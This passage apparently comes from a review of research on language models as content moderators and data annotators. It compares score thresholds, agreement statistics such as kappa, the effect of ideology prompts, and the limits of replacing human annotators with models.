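
Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral. They built the sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive statements. For hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool.

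Two systems can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision, because their thresholds differ. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, while Mistral's flagged those above 0.629. Both would flag a sentence that scored 0.45 on OpenAI's tool and 0.65 on Mistral's, but if it scored 0.50 on both, only OpenAI's would flag it. Some gaps were too large for different thresholds to account for, such as when positive statements about "alt-right members" scored 0.957 on Mistral's tool and 0.000 on GPT-4o. Mistral's tool apparently based its score on the group mentioned, while GPT-4o based its score on what the sentence said about the group.

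Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so the models may have disagreed partly about what the term means. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models that process both images and text agreed with each other more when given detailed policy rules, especially on borderline content. Agreement was nearly perfect on safe posts and generally lower on posts that had been moderated or came close to it. The high figure for safe posts means little, because the study used AC1, an agreement measure that stays high when one label dominates.

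Written rules can bring models' thresholds closer together, as they do for people. But models trained on similar text may misread a rule in the same way, and their agreement would then hide the mistake.

A model's judgments can change when the prompt gives it a different political identity. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), the average kappa between versions of Llama-3.1-70B with different ideologies was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.39 on another. At least one version disagreed with the others on 42% of items in the first dataset and 96% in the second, but those percentages rise with the number of versions, so kappa is a better measure of agreement. Kappa between versions with the same ideology was only 0.77 and 0.56, so ideology explains just part of the variation.

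### Replacing annotators with language models

The case for using language models as annotators is that they are cheap, don't get tired, and can produce labels that match people's labels about as often as people's labels match each other. If a platform changes its policy, it can use a model to relabel a whole dataset.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models with human moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's own moderation service on 84–91% of posts, and human moderators agreed with each other on 83–92%. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model used as an annotator matched 86.4% of the existing human labels on 7,838 texts.

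A model can be close to human agreement overall and still differ from people in a systematic way, so these results need not conflict with the poor performance on contested posts. The model in the second study labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 270 that people had called hateful. Two human annotators who disagreed as often might have made the two kinds of error in equal numbers.

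The quality of the human labels also affects the comparison. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) measured how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified harmful videos in three countries.

| | Two annotators (kappa) | Gemini and human labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Sweden | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Italy | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Gemini's kappa was 69–74% of the human kappa in every country. According to the study, its low score in France mainly reflects disagreement among the French annotators. The French videos may also have been harder for both people and the model. Either way, the French score alone would make the model look worse than it is.

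Consistent labels are a more doubtful benefit. In the threshold model, people's thresholds average 5. If a language model always used a threshold of 4, it would label a post of severity 4.5 "hateful" every time. Only 37% of people would do the same, and two people would agree on the label 53% of the time. Kappa between the language model's runs would be 1, yet most people would disagree with its label on every post of severity between 4 and 5. A classifier trained and tested on those labels could learn the same threshold and get a perfect score.

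Adding more runs can't reveal this error, because each run repeats it. Using several models would reveal some disagreement, but their thresholds may not vary as people's do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models agree with each other more than people do, which may hide valuable human disagreement. This is a strong argument against replacing annotators with models for a descriptive dataset.

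When labels are prescriptive, a platform wants one threshold for enforcing its policy, and a model that applies it consistently could be better than a large team whose members each apply their own. People who know the policy need to check on borderline posts that the model uses the policy's threshold, because a model with the wrong one can still label nearly all the clear posts correctly. They should repeat the check whenever the model or prompt changes. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which examines prompts that present tweets one at a time or in batches, describes language-model labels as reliable but sensitive to the design of the task.

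A compromise is to let a model label the clear posts and send contested ones to people, but this depends on finding the contested posts. When GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the Arabic annotators would vote, it marked about 27% of comments as contested. The published scores imply that about 43% of those were actually contested, compared with 31% of all the comments, and that the model missed about six in ten contested comments. People would therefore also have to label a random sample of the posts the model marked as clear, with several votes on each, so that researchers could estimate how much disagreement the model was missing.
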